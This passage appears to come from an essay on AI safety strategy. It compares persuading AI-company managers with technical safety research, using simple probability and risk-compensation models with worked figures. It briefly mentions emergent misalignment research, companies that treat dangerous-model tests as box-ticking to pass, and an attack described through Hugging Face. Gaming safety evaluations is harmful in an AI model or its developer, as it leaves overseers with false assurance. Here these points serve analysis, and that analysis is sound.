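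Altman had accepted the argument more than a decade before OpenAI paused training in 2026. Axios reports that he told interviewers the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself. The accident seems to have affected his conduct more than another argument could have. His earlier opinions may still have mattered, since an executive who thought the danger was science fiction might have treated the attack as an ordinary software fault.

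People can easily say they have changed their minds. Surveys and signatures don't show what a persuaded manager later did, or whether the manager would have done it anyway, so people who fund outreach should ask about both.

### How each kind of work depends on the other

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a safe method will exist when developers need it, and a 60 per cent chance that they will use it if it exists. The chance that both happen is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. Raising the first chance by ten percentage points adds six points to the total, while raising the second by ten adds only two. The outsider should work on whichever chance is lower, unless the other is much easier to raise. Yudkowsky and the post's writer disagreed in 2011 largely because Yudkowsky thought the first chance was tiny and would stay tiny however many researchers took safety seriously.

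Each kind of work also affects what the other can achieve. *Safety culture for AI is important* argues that where people do not care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, as when car companies cheated on emissions tests. A better test for dangerous models would not help much at a company that only wanted to pass it. Managers who do care about safety still need researchers to develop methods they can use, and demonstrations often persuade them better than essays do. For example, Betley and Evans' discovery of emergent misalignment led Anthropic to change its training.

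Technical work can even backfire if a company responds to better safety methods by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this when their cars became safer. To see how it could happen with AI, let S stand for the quality of safety methods and C for how far a company pushes its models' capabilities. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The company values a world without advanced AI at k and a world with it at k + C, and counts a catastrophe as 0. It then chooses C to maximise

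(k + C) × e^(−C/S),

which gives C = S − k, as long as S is larger than k.

If k = 1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61 per cent. If researchers then double S to 4, the company chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. If persuasion instead raises k to 1.5 while S stays at 2, because managers place more value on what a catastrophe would destroy, the company chooses C = 0.5 and the chance rises to 78 per cent. Raising S to 4 and k to 3 also gives 78 per cent but leaves C at 1, so the risk falls without any loss of AI's benefits.

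The backfire happens only if the company chooses its own pace. If competition fixes C at 1 whatever the company wants, doubling S raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61 to 78 per cent, and persuading the company's managers changes nothing. Pachocki's account of why OpenAI pursues self-improving AI is closer to this case, which favours technical research and agreements that bind every developer. The pauses of 2026 suggest that companies can delay their work by at least a few weeks, and within that limit their managers' beliefs still matter.
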